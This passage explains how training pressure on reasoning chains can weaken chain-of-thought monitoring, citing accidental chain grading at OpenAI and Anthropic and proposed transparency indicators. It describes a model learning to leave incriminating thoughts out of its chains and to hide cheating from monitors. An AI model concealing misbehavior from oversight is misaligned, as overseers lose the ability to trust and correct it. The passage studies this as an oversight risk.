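Developers can also put pressure on the content of chains by mistake. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains while it trains reasoning models, but it found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model rewarded for chains that show no misbehavior may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it does misbehave. Anyone who judged the model by its admissions would then see an improvement even if its behavior hadn't changed.

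Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake, as Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring chains, so protecting them was not among the company's top priorities. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such leaks among several ways training can make chains less useful for oversight, and adds another, rewarding the wrong thing.

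Outsiders can't see most of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest condition to fail is where monitoring first broke down. Pruning scores would be a poor indicator, because a model that had learned not to mention its cheating could still write chains whose remaining steps were all necessary.
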